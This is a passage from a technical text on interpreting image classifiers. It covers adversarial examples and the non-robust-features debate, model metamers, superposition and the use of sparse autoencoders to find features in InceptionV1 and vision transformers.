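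A unit's weights can help show whether it detects dog heads or fur, without new images. A dog-head detector should have excitatory weights from eye and snout units at particular positions in its window, as the units for left-facing and right-facing heads do. A fur detector should draw mainly on units for fur-like patterns, with similar weights across the window. If the weights and the results from test images support different conclusions, at least one part of the explanation is wrong.

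## Patterns that networks use and people cannot see

Classifiers respond to visible features such as fur, snouts and outlines, but also to patterns too faint for people to see. The main evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images changed in ways that fool a network but that people don't notice. In a well-known case, a network labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after such a change.

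Researchers usually make these images with projected gradient descent, or PGD, which works much like feature visualisation but starts from a photograph and moves the output towards a chosen wrong label $t$:

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_k-\alpha\,\nabla_x L(x_k,t)\big)$$

The loss $L$ is large when the network's output is far from the label $t$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. If a step takes the image further than $\varepsilon$ from the original photograph, $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves it back within that distance.

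Such small changes can matter because their effects add up. A colour photograph of 32×32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. Suppose a network multiplies each number by a weight of +1 or −1 and adds the results. Raising every number with a weight of +1 by 0.01, and lowering every number with a weight of −1 by the same amount, increases the total by about 31. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift the total by about 0.6. A network can therefore cope with camera noise and still fail when an equally faint pattern matches its weights.

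Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that really do predict the label. Many researchers had regarded these examples as faults caused by chance patterns in the training set or by the large number of dimensions in an image.

### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over the dataset is 0 and its variance is 1. For two categories, such as cat ($y=+1$) and dog ($y=-1$), a feature is $\rho$-useful if

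$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\ge\rho,\qquad \rho>0$$

In words, the feature tends to be positive for cats and negative for dogs. It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the most damaging change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma,\qquad \gamma>0$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, with $\rho$ clearly above zero, but does not meet the second for any $\gamma$, even zero.

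Suppose one feature measures ear shape and another measures a faint pattern in the pixels, and both are always either +1 or −1 on unaltered photographs. Ear shape agrees with the label in 90% of photographs, so its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The faint pattern agrees in 80%, so its usefulness is 0.6. If an invisible change to each photograph can shift the ear measurement by 0.1 and the pattern measurement by 1.5, an attack can lower their usefulness to 0.7 and −0.9, which means ear shape is still good evidence for the label but the pattern now points, on average, to the wrong animal.

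Ordinary training has no reason to prefer the ears, because it rewards anything that helps to predict the label. Adversarial training changes this by altering each training image in the most damaging permitted way and teaching the network to give the original label anyway:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. A network that relies on the faint pattern now does badly in training.

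These definitions involve human vision only through the choice of $\Delta(x)$, which is limited to changes that people do not notice. If such a change reverses a feature, people cannot have been reading that feature from the image.

### Training a network on wrong labels

To test whether such patterns exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which these patterns were the only helpful clue to the label. They began with a ResNet-50 trained normally on CIFAR-10. For each training photograph, they chose a wrong category, altered the photograph slightly until the network assigned it to that category, and changed the label to match. A photograph of a cat might still look like the same cat but carry the label "deer". The largest change allowed, if spread evenly over the image, would move each colour value by about two of the 255 steps on its scale.

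They then trained new networks from scratch on these images and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They chose each wrong category at random in one version of the training set and by a fixed rule in the other, such as labeling every cat a "deer". They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer categories.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
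|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule result is more striking because every visible clue in its training images is misleading. If the new network had learned from the whiskers and ears in those images, it would have associated them with "deer" and would label ordinary cats as deer. To label ordinary deer correctly, it must have learned from patterns the alterations added. The test photographs were unaltered, so those patterns must also occur naturally in photographs of deer, where people do not see them.

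A companion experiment tried to remove the fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and let $g(x)$ be its activations in the penultimate layer. For each photograph $x$, they started from an unrelated photograph and adjusted it into a new image $x_r$ with nearly the same activations as $x$, by minimising $\lVert g(x_r)-g(x)\rVert$. A network trained in the ordinary way on these new images was accurate and resisted attacks fairly well. When the activations came from a normally trained network instead, the new images mostly looked like the unrelated photographs they had started from. Training on them still gave good accuracy on ordinary photographs, but almost no resistance to attacks.

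Different networks also share these patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often normally trained networks of that architecture were fooled by adversarial examples made for the original ResNet-50. Shared patterns would explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another.

### The 2019 objections

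The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test these claims. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commenters independently reproduced the relabelling experiment and that no attempt at replication failed. Researchers instead disagreed about what the result means.

The alterations may have contained faint traces of ordinary visible features. An attack that moves a photograph towards "deer" might make it slightly more deer-shaped, and with random labels even a weak trace would help. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with ten simple features that small changes provably could not reverse. A linear classifier using only these features learned enough from the random-label images to reach 23.5% on CIFAR-10's test set, so visible features explain part of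 the 63.3%. With the fixed-rule images it reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the fixed-rule result.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from unaltered photographs with wrong labels. Wallace briefly trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, to a test accuracy of 63.1%, then ran it on the training photographs and kept only the 18,768 it misclassified, labelled with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. Wallace explains this as distillation, in which one network is trained on another's outputs and comes to behave like it. On this view, the relabelling experiment is also a case of distillation.

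Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the new network picks up the first network's features. They argue that this supports their case, because features that did not work on ordinary photographs would not help the new network. In their example, a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs might label a horse in a field "frog", and a new network trained on that mistake would learn a rule that is often right.

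However, people can easily see a green background, so learning from a network's mistakes does not by itself reveal invisible patterns. The fixed-rule experiment does reveal them, because the only link between each image and its new label that helps on the test is a change people cannot see.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made adversarial examples that contain no useful pattern. The method looks for a change that fools one network $f$ but not a group of ten others, $f_i$, trained on the same task. It minimises

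$$L(f,x,t)+\mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i,x,y)\big]$$

where $t$ is the wrong label and $y$ the right one. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed rule that moved each label one place along the list of categories. The table gives results for two ways of limiting the change. The first limits the change to each colour value ($L_\infty$), and the second limits the overall length of the change ($L_2$).

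| Attack | Fools the original network | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy after training on the attacked images | Predictions that follow the shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $L_\infty$ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, $L_\infty$ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, $L_2$ | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, $L_2$ | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's images fooled the original network almost every time but rarely fooled others. A network trained on them learned to associate the visible clue with the wrong label. So a network can be sensitive to an invisible change that is unrelated to any pattern in the data.

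A second demonstration used images that were either all black or all white, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. This task has no subtle pattern to find, and a simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. But after a ResNet-18 had learned its training set almost perfectly, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 reversed nearly all its answers on new images. Stopping the training early produced a robust network.

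Engstrom and colleagues replied that some adversarial examples use features that help with ordinary photographs, so fixing the bugs will not remove all adversarial examples. They said they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset alone causes them. They also argued that networks trained on their fixed-rule images relied more on the hidden clue than on the visible one. Nakkiran's PGD results support this for the $L_2$ attack, but the visible clue had more influence under the $L_\infty$ attack.

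The objections narrow the original claim but do not overturn it. Ordinary photographs contain patterns that people do not see, and a network can classify many of these photographs from those patterns alone. The experiment does not measure how much a normally trained network relies on the patterns when visible features are also available and indicate the correct class.

### Images that match only inside the network

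Adversarial examples involve differences that people cannot see but that change a network's output. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, studied the reverse case, in which differences obvious to people barely affect the network. In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look identical. A model metamer is an image that differs from a photograph but produces nearly the same activations at some stage of a network.

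The method resembles the companion experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, except that it starts from white noise. If $h_n(x)$ is the full set of activations at stage $n$ for photograph $x$, the program adjusts the noise image $x'$ to minimise

$$\frac{\lVert h_n(x')-h_n(x)\rVert}{\lVert h_n(x)\rVert}$$

Feather and colleagues accepted a metamer only if, on three measures, its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than two random photographs' activations match each other. The network also had to give it the same label as the photograph. Because each stage works only from the output of the one before, a close match at stage $n$ carries through to all later stages. Earlier stages need not match, so the image can differ from the photograph in any way that the network has discarded by stage $n$.

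People then saw each image briefly and chose one of 16 categories. In the first experiment, 22 participants judged metamers from five networks trained on ImageNet. Metamers from early stages looked much like the original photographs and were easy to recognise. Recognition fell at later stages, and at the last ones it was close to chance, about 6%. Many of these late metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers followed no consistent pattern. Five more networks trained on larger datasets gave the same result, as did networks trained without labels.

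Metamers from networks trained on Stylised ImageNet, the repainted photographs that made a ResNet-50 rely more on shape, were also as hard to recognise as those from ordinary networks. A preference for texture therefore does not explain why people cannot recognise the metamers.

When Feather and colleagues showed the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50 to their other vision models, most failed to give the right label. Across all the networks and stages, the metamers that people recognised best were also the ones that other networks recognised best. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be specific to that network. By contrast, over half of the adversarial examples that Nakkiran made with PGD fooled a newly trained network.

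People might also have blind spots of this kind that others do not share, but nobody can test this without access to all the activity in a person's visual system. Feather and colleagues doubt that recognition systems must have such blind spots, because changing a network's training or design made its metamers much easier for people to recognise.

Adversarial training was one of these changes. It made late-stage metamers clearly more recognisable to both people and other networks, whereas training with random changes of the same size did not. People still recognised these metamers less well than natural photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those more resistant to attack did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers; the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

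In another comparison, two modified versions of AlexNet resisted attacks equally well, but one had much more recognisable metamers. That version blurs its activations slightly before shrinking the grid, which prevents aliasing, an error in which fine patterns turn into false coarse ones. The improvement appeared mainly in the middle stages.

An unrecognisable metamer shows that an image can produce the network's activations for "cat" without looking like a cat. It does not show that the network uses noise to process photographs. The program that generates the metamer starts from noise, which can remain wherever the network is insensitive to it. The same activations may still be a good guide to cats in real photographs, because those do not contain such noise.

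### What a readable picture may leave out

The two mismatches matter for feature visualisation because the network may use some of the fine patterns that regularisers suppress. Ilyas and colleagues make this criticism, citing the 2017 article on feature visualisation, and argue that methods which impose human expectations on an explanation hide features the network uses. They also argue that an explanation cannot be both readable and faithful while the network relies on non-robust features, so the solution has to start with how the network is trained.

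Feather and colleagues left regularisers out of their main experiments for the same reason. They also found that adding a common smoothness penalty to the procedure made the metamers of a standard AlexNet easier to recognise, although less so than adversarial training did. The penalty did not change the network, so a researcher who saw only the smoother pictures would have thought its features were closer to human ones than they were.

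Regularisers also remove some patterns that are not features. The checkerboard patterns come partly from the network's design, and results from the AlexNet with reduced aliasing suggest that careless downsampling also contributes to unrecognisable metamers. Nakkiran's attacks show that a network can respond strongly to a pattern that never helps it on real photographs. A noisy unregularised picture may therefore show patterns that the unit uses, patterns that it responds to but does not use, or both.

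Real photographs can help separate these possibilities, which optimised pictures alone cannot do. A researcher could take photographs that excite a unit, filter out the fine detail that the regulariser suppresses, and measure how far the activation falls. If it fell only slightly, the readable picture would have left out little that matters to the unit on those photographs. A large drop would be harder to interpret, because the filter also removes visible detail such as fur and print. The high-low frequency detectors are a reassuring case, because they responded as expected to simple drawn patterns that were not made by optimisation.

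Fine detail in an image can carry information about its label. In the *Distill* discussion, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer described networks that learned to classify images from their high-frequency components alone, which look meaningless to people. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed this as another example of useful features that people cannot understand.

### Real regularities, artefacts or interference

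If a faint pattern helps predict the labels of new photographs, we might naturally call it a real property of the things in them. A camera may record regularities in fur or foliage that people cannot see. X-ray images seem to contain such regularities, since networks can predict a patient's race from them. Ilyas and colleagues lean towards this view, in which non-robust features are as legitimate as ears and tails and seem strange only to people.

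In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner asks which of these features are real aspects of the world and which are artefacts, meaning by-products of the way deep networks process data. He thinks predictive success is not enough to tell them apart. Lens flare is a familiar artefact of photography. The bright rings are not objects in the scene but light scattered inside the lens. They still reliably indicate a strong light near the edge of the frame, so a classifier could use them to predict "sunny" and be right nearly every time.

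Buckner concludes that deep learning needs a theory of artefacts, as other sciences have for their instruments. Scientists who understand an artefact can correct for it or use it knowingly, but they draw false conclusions if they mistake it for a property of the object. In a journal article, *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, Buckner adds that some attacks do not depend on faint detail. Denoising or rotating the image defeated some of the early attacks, including the panda, but later ones that used nonsense images or added meaningless patches to normal photographs still worked after such changes.

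The relabelling experiment cannot rule out artefacts, because the network that supplied the alterations and the network that learned from them were trained in the same way and could share the same artefacts. A real regularity should be useful to a wider range of systems. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) makes this argument about non-robust features taken from networks trained with labels. It disputes their general usefulness because they help much less under other kinds of training.

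Another objection is that the patterns may be less alien than they look. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), some non-robust features respond to small patterns that seem meaningless on their own but are entangled with patterns belonging to visible features. Such a feature might respond to a few pixels of fur texture, for example. Other non-robust features respond to accidents of the dataset that have nothing to do with visible features. If most are of the first kind, people miss the patterns because they are small, even though the patterns are related to features people can see.

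A third explanation, superposition, attributes the weakness to how the network stores its features. Suppose the direction for "deer" overlaps with the directions of 100 other features by 0.05 each. An attacker who activates each of those features at a strength of 0.1 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the reading for "deer", half of what a real deer would produce. The alteration looks like noise because it contains faint traces of many unrelated things. Ordinary photographs activate few features at once, so the interference stays small.

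Elhage and colleagues found a link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in their toy models but hesitated to say how much of the vulnerability it explains in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggested that superposition might be the main cause. They trained toy networks to store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks that stored more features per dimension were generally easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped where the features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension and roughly halved the average interference between features in the networks they compared.

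In a real classifier, Gorton and Lewis could change only the robustness. As mentioned earlier, they got better reconstructions of robust versions of ResNet18. They also counted how many learned directions a sparse autoencoder needed to describe each image. In the last group of layers, ordinary photographs activated about 126 directions on average, and photographs altered with PGD activated about 351. A weaker, single-step attack raised the average only to 128.

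The increase in active features fits Gorton and Lewis's account, since an attack that works through many small overlaps should activate more features. But an autoencoder trained on normal activations might also use more directions because the attacked activations are unlike its training data. The better reconstructions could also have another explanation, because adversarial training discourages reliance on fragile patterns and so could leave fewer features to reconstruct, whether or not their directions overlap. Gorton and Lewis saw no alternative explanation for the reconstructions, but they acknowledge that they could not vary superposition directly in a real network.

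Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, could vary it, by narrowing a layer just before the output. They began with a small linear network, for which they worked out the best attack in advance. If $W_e$ is the table of weights that compresses the input and $w_j$ is the direction for class $j$, the most efficient change from class $j$ to class $k$ is

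$$\delta\propto W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j)$$

The formula changes each part of the input according to how closely its direction aligns with the move from one class to the other. The attacks PGD found closely matched the formula's predictions, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97.

The experiment also suggests why attacks transfer between networks. When the artificial features occurred independently, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data favoured a single arrangement, 98% transferred. Patterns in the data can therefore make networks share a weakness, even if the weakness lies in how they store features.

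To measure the match in the CIFAR-10 vision transformers described earlier, Stevinson and colleagues looked at the classes not directly involved in an attack. They correlated how much the attack pushed the image towards each class with how much that class's direction overlapped with the attack. For example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also pushed the image towards "ship" and away from "horse". The correlation fell from 0.89 with two dimensions for the ten classes to 0.16 with ten dimensions, where attacks still succeeded. The narrowest networks were also poor classifiers, with an accuracy of 58.7% against 89.3% for the widest.

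The effect also appeared without an artificially narrow layer. Strong weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. With the weakest penalty, however, overlap again explained little of how the attacks worked.

This work from 2025 and 2026 shows that superposition causes adversarial examples in toy models and probably contributes to them in networks with few effective dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples but not necessary. Their results concern output classes, so it is still unknown what makes hidden units in InceptionV1 or ResNet-50 sensitive to faint patterns.

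The new evidence does not refute Ilyas and colleagues either. A pattern can be a real regularity in photographs and still be fragile because the network stores it along a direction that overlaps with those of other features. The accounts differ on what would happen if a network had room to keep its features separate. The feature should remain easy to reverse if its fragility comes from the pattern itself, and become robust if the fragility comes from overlap. Testing this in an ordinary classifier would require a way to reduce the overlap between hidden features without changing which features the network learns, and nobody has found one yet.

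## Replacing units with learned directions

If a network stores its features along overlapping directions, examining single units is a poor way to find them. Researchers can instead train a sparse autoencoder, a small second network, to find better directions in a layer's activation space without changing the classifier. If learned features fail to match human parts only because units mix several features, the mismatch should largely disappear when these directions replace the units.

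*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* introduced a forerunner of this approach in 2018, using matrix factorisation to group a layer's activations for one photograph. The method arranges the activations in a table with a row for each position and a column for each unit. It then approximates this table as the product of two smaller ones, which hold a few directions and the strength of each direction at each position. A few groups can then stand in for hundreds of units. But the groups fit only that photograph, whereas an autoencoder learns one set of directions for a whole dataset.

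### Encoder, code and dictionary

Researchers first run many photographs through the classifier and collect one layer's activations at many positions. The autoencoder then processes each list of activations $h$ in three steps:

1. The encoder computes a score for each candidate feature, as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. There are usually several times as many candidates as units.
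2. A ReLU turns the scores into the sparse code, $a$, in which most entries should be zero.
3. The decoder multiplies each non-zero entry by that feature's direction and adds up the results. This gives $\hat h$, a reconstruction of the original activations.

The full set of directions is the dictionary. With $h$ for the activations, the equations in Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, are

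$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b_{\text{dec}}$$

where each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary and the $b$ terms are constants. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k a_k$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises large codes. A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser code and a less accurate reconstruction.

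The layer of two units from earlier, with directions for dog, car and lamp 120 degrees apart, shows what the penalty does. Suppose the dictionary already contains those three directions. A patch with a dog and a car has activations $(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, and the table compares four codes for it:

| Code (dog, car, lamp) | Squared error | Sum of the code | Loss with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
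| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0.20 |
| (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) | 0 | 3.5 | 0.35 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.35 |
| (0.9, 0.9, 0) | 0.01 | 1.8 | 0.19 |

The codes (1, 1, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) both reconstruct the patch exactly, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. The penalty favours the first, which leaves out the imaginary lamp. It also shrinks the correct code slightly, since the loss is lowest at (0.9, 0.9, 0), which understates both features. Many recent autoencoders avoid this shrinkage with a design called Top-K, which keeps only the $k$ highest scores and needs no penalty.

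The encoder produces (0.5, 0.5, 0) if its weights equal the dictionary's directions and its constants are zero. Other weights would do better on this patch, but no choice of weights gives the exact code for every mixture of the three features, because each entry comes from a single weighted sum.

The penalty can also favour the wrong dictionary. If dogs and cars usually appeared together, one direction for the pair would reconstruct this patch with a loss of 0.1, half that of the correct code. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) list this fault as feature composition. They also list feature splitting, in which one concept is split across several directions, and feature absorption, in which a general feature stops responding to cases that a more specialised one covers.

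The loss doesn't measure whether people can understand the learned features. Researchers usually aim for a large dictionary, sparse codes and directions that are nearly at right angles. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) points out that these conditions may be necessary for finding features that people understand, but don't guarantee it.

### The missing curve detectors of InceptionV1

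In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied the method to five early layers of the network, up to block 3b. The dictionaries had two to eight times as many directions as the layers had units. Gorton took activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, favouring positions with strong responses so that training would not be mostly on blank backgrounds.

None of the known curve detectors in block 3b responded to curves at certain orientations. Gorton tested the learned directions on drawn curves of different orientations and radii. Some directions closely matched the known detectors, while others responded to curves at the missing orientations. The network therefore detected these orientations too, using combinations of units that could not be found by examining one unit at a time.

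The dictionaries also separated several mixed units:

| Unit | What earlier work or Gorton saw in it | What the dictionary separated it into |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d1:44 | Olah and colleagues could not categorise it | Brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrast and complex line patterns |
| mixed3b:376 | Boundaries, preferably with fur on one side | A general boundary detector and one specific to fur |
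| mixed3b:359 | Curves in two very different orientations | Two single-curve detectors and a remaining double-curve detector |

The remaining double-curve detector was puzzling because the dictionary already contained a separate direction for each curve. Gorton suspected an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the double-curve feature's maximum response fell and the maximum responses of the two single-curve features rose. This supports the suspicion, but it also shows that the features found depend on the sparsity penalty, which the researcher chooses.

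The network's parallel branches caused another difficulty. Gorton at first trained dictionaries on one branch of each block, expecting each feature to stay within the branch whose filter size suited it best. In a later dictionary for all of block 3b, many features spread across branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on the 5×5 branch, so a dictionary for a single branch misses part of what the block represents.

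Gorton calls the work a very early report and gives examples, but doesn't count how many mixed units the method can separate. Gorton sampled photographs from ten levels of activation, which gives better evidence of what the features mean than looking only at the images that activate them most, but nobody tested whether other people would describe the features the same way. Block 3b is also five blocks below the unit for cats, foxes and cars. Bozoukov concludes that understanding the whole network will require automated descriptions and displays of all the features at once.

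These results mainly concern one of the four ways a unit can fail to match a natural part, which is by mixing unrelated things. Better directions can separate features without making them any more like the parts people recognise. For example, a boundary with fur on one side and a brightness gradient are both cleaner features than the original unit measured, but few people would have listed either in advance.

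### Asking people where and what

Colin and colleagues tested learned directions on people, using six vision transformers. Two were supervised models, a small and a base-sized ViT trained with category labels. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on large datasets for reuse in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text.

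For each model, the researchers trained a Top-K autoencoder on the last layer they studied, with ten times as many directions as the layer had dimensions. They chose 559 photographs from different categories and, for each photograph, the three features that contributed most to the predicted label. Participants judged these features rather than a random sample of the autoencoder's features.

Participants saw an optimised picture of a feature and nine photographs that strongly activated it, with heatmaps showing where. In one task they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. The score compares the click with a heatmap of the new photograph. If $p$ is the share of pixels with values no higher than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ is the corresponding share for the heatmap's mean value, then

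$$s=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p}{2p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu\\[2ex] \dfrac12+\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{2(1-p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance. If the mean is at the 70th percentile, a click at the 85th percentile scores 0.75. This adjustment lets researchers fairly compare features that respond in one small spot with features that respond over half the picture.

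In the other task, participants described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The descriptions were scored automatically in two ways. Plausibility measures how well a description fits the most active areas of the nine photographs, according to CLIP, and has a chance level of 0.19. Agreement measures how similarly different people described the same feature. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 participants who passed attention and understanding checks.

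| Model | Where (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, small, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT, base, supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People could usually find the right area, even for the lowest-scoring models. But all four foundation models scored below both supervised ones on location, plausibility and agreement. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may develop "superhuman" features, which are useful for the task but hard for people to understand.

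The measurements suggest a simpler explanation. Models whose features responded in small, well-defined areas scored higher on both tasks, with a correlation of 0.91 on the location task. Many features in the foundation models respond over large areas, which makes it hard for a person to tell what those areas have in common. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, did much better than DINOv2 on the location task.

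The researchers found no significant link between a model's interpretability scores and its accuracy on standard tasks. But they compared only six models, so they could easily have missed a real one. The correlations with ImageNet accuracy were between −0.48 and −0.60, which is consistent with either a moderate trade-off or none.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, yet those features ranked last for location and agreement and second to last for plausibility. Colin and colleagues also show individual features that participants named confidently but, judging by the plausibility score, wrongly. The score comes from CLIP, a model that may fail to recognise a good description of an unusual pattern. However, the results were broadly stable with six other scoring models, so such failures are less likely to be a general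 explanation.

All six models are transformers, so these scores are not direct evidence about InceptionV1 or ResNet-50, and the gap between supervised and foundation models may not exist among convolutional networks. The method still applies to convolutional networks, because the autoencoder and the two tasks require only a list of activations at each position, which a convolutional layer also produces. The warning about confidence probably applies too, because it concerns how people interpret pictures. Colin and colleagues also describe their earlier work on convolutional networks, where tests based on single units hid differences between networks because superposition affects some more than others.

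### Changing a feature and redrawing the image

A feature for the colour of a bird's breast and one for its texture may have nearly identical top images and heatmaps, which makes them easy to misname. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tried to separate such features by changing one and turning the altered activations back into an image. For a patch with activations $h$, they compute

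$$h'=h+(\gamma-1)\,a_k\,d_k$$

where $a_k$ is the feature's strength, $d_k$ is its direction and $\gamma$ sets the new strength as a multiple of the old. A second model, trained to reconstruct images from these activations, then draws the result. If raising the feature adds spots but leaves the colour alone, the feature probably concerns spots.

To measure how much this helps, the researchers gave a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, different kinds of evidence about a feature and had it choose which of two new photographs activated the feature more. For DINOv3 features on a dataset of North American birds, it chose correctly 62.8% of the time with a written description, 66.3% with the strongest images and 73.0% with both strong and weak images. Adding the redrawn images raised accuracy to 74.8%. On ImageNet, however, adding them to the strong and weak images lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 76.2%.

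Guessing would give 50%, so the written descriptions captured rather little of what the bird features measure. This fits the 2018 argument that words lose detail. But the judge was a language model, and people might do better or worse with the same evidence.

### Measures of interpretability that disagree

Human studies are expensive, so researchers often judge a dictionary by automatic measures. Chiaburu and colleagues compared seven of these across 27 combinations of autoencoder type, transformer and dataset. Some cover only mathematical properties, such as reconstruction accuracy or the overlap between directions. Two are meant to assess meaning. The monosemanticity score is based on whether the images that activate a feature resemble one another, and the autointerpretability score is based on whether a verbal explanation predicts the feature's activity.

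The researchers adapted the autointerpretability score from work on language models. A program cuts each image into a 4×4 grid, and a captioning model describes each square. A language model uses the captions and the feature's activations to generate an explanation of the feature. It then uses that explanation to predict how strongly the feature responds to each square of other images, from their captions alone. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

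Of the 21 pairs of measures, only three had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those went in an unexpected direction. For example, sparser codes went with more overlap between directions, although in theory, sparse autoencoders should have both sparse codes and little overlap. The two measures of meaning did not agree. Reconstruction was accurate throughout, but the average autointerpretability score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, so a dictionary can rebuild activations very well even if its features are hard to explain.

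The disagreement is real, but some of the dictionaries were not good examples of the method. In the basic autoencoders, about half of the features were active at once, so the code was not sparse. Another measure was at its maximum in 23 of the 27 combinations, so it varied too little to correlate with anything. The autointerpretability score also depends on captions, so a coherent feature that the captions don't describe would score poorly. A small user study supports the score, as people's results correlated with the language model's at 0.62, but it covered only two features, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

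Overlap between directions may not be a fault at all. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that it matters only when two features are active together. They measure the interference between features $i$ and $j$ as

$$I_{ij}=\rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the overlap of the directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is how often both features are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their strengths when they are. With $M_{ij}=1$, an overlap of 0.5 between features that coincide in 1% of cases gives an interference of 0.005. An overlap of only 0.1 between features that coincide half the time gives 0.05, which is ten times as much. A measure that looks at the dictionary alone would rank these pairs the wrong way round.

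### Tests against annotated concepts

Klotz and colleagues compared dictionaries with human labels on photographs, much as Network Dissection did for units. One of their datasets, CUB, has labels for 312 bird attributes, such as the colour or pattern of the belly. For each attribute, their program finds the feature whose activity best matches the label. It then sets aside the labelled photographs this feature covers, looks for another feature to match the rest, and stops after three features or when the match no longer improves. The program allows several features per label because a dictionary may split "striped belly" into stripes and belly.

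A feature could still match an attribute only because it responds to something else that often appears with it. To test this, the researchers used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a plain breast and a spotted one, and discarded failed edits by hand. If the matched features respond to the spots themselves, they should switch on when the spots appear and off when they disappear.

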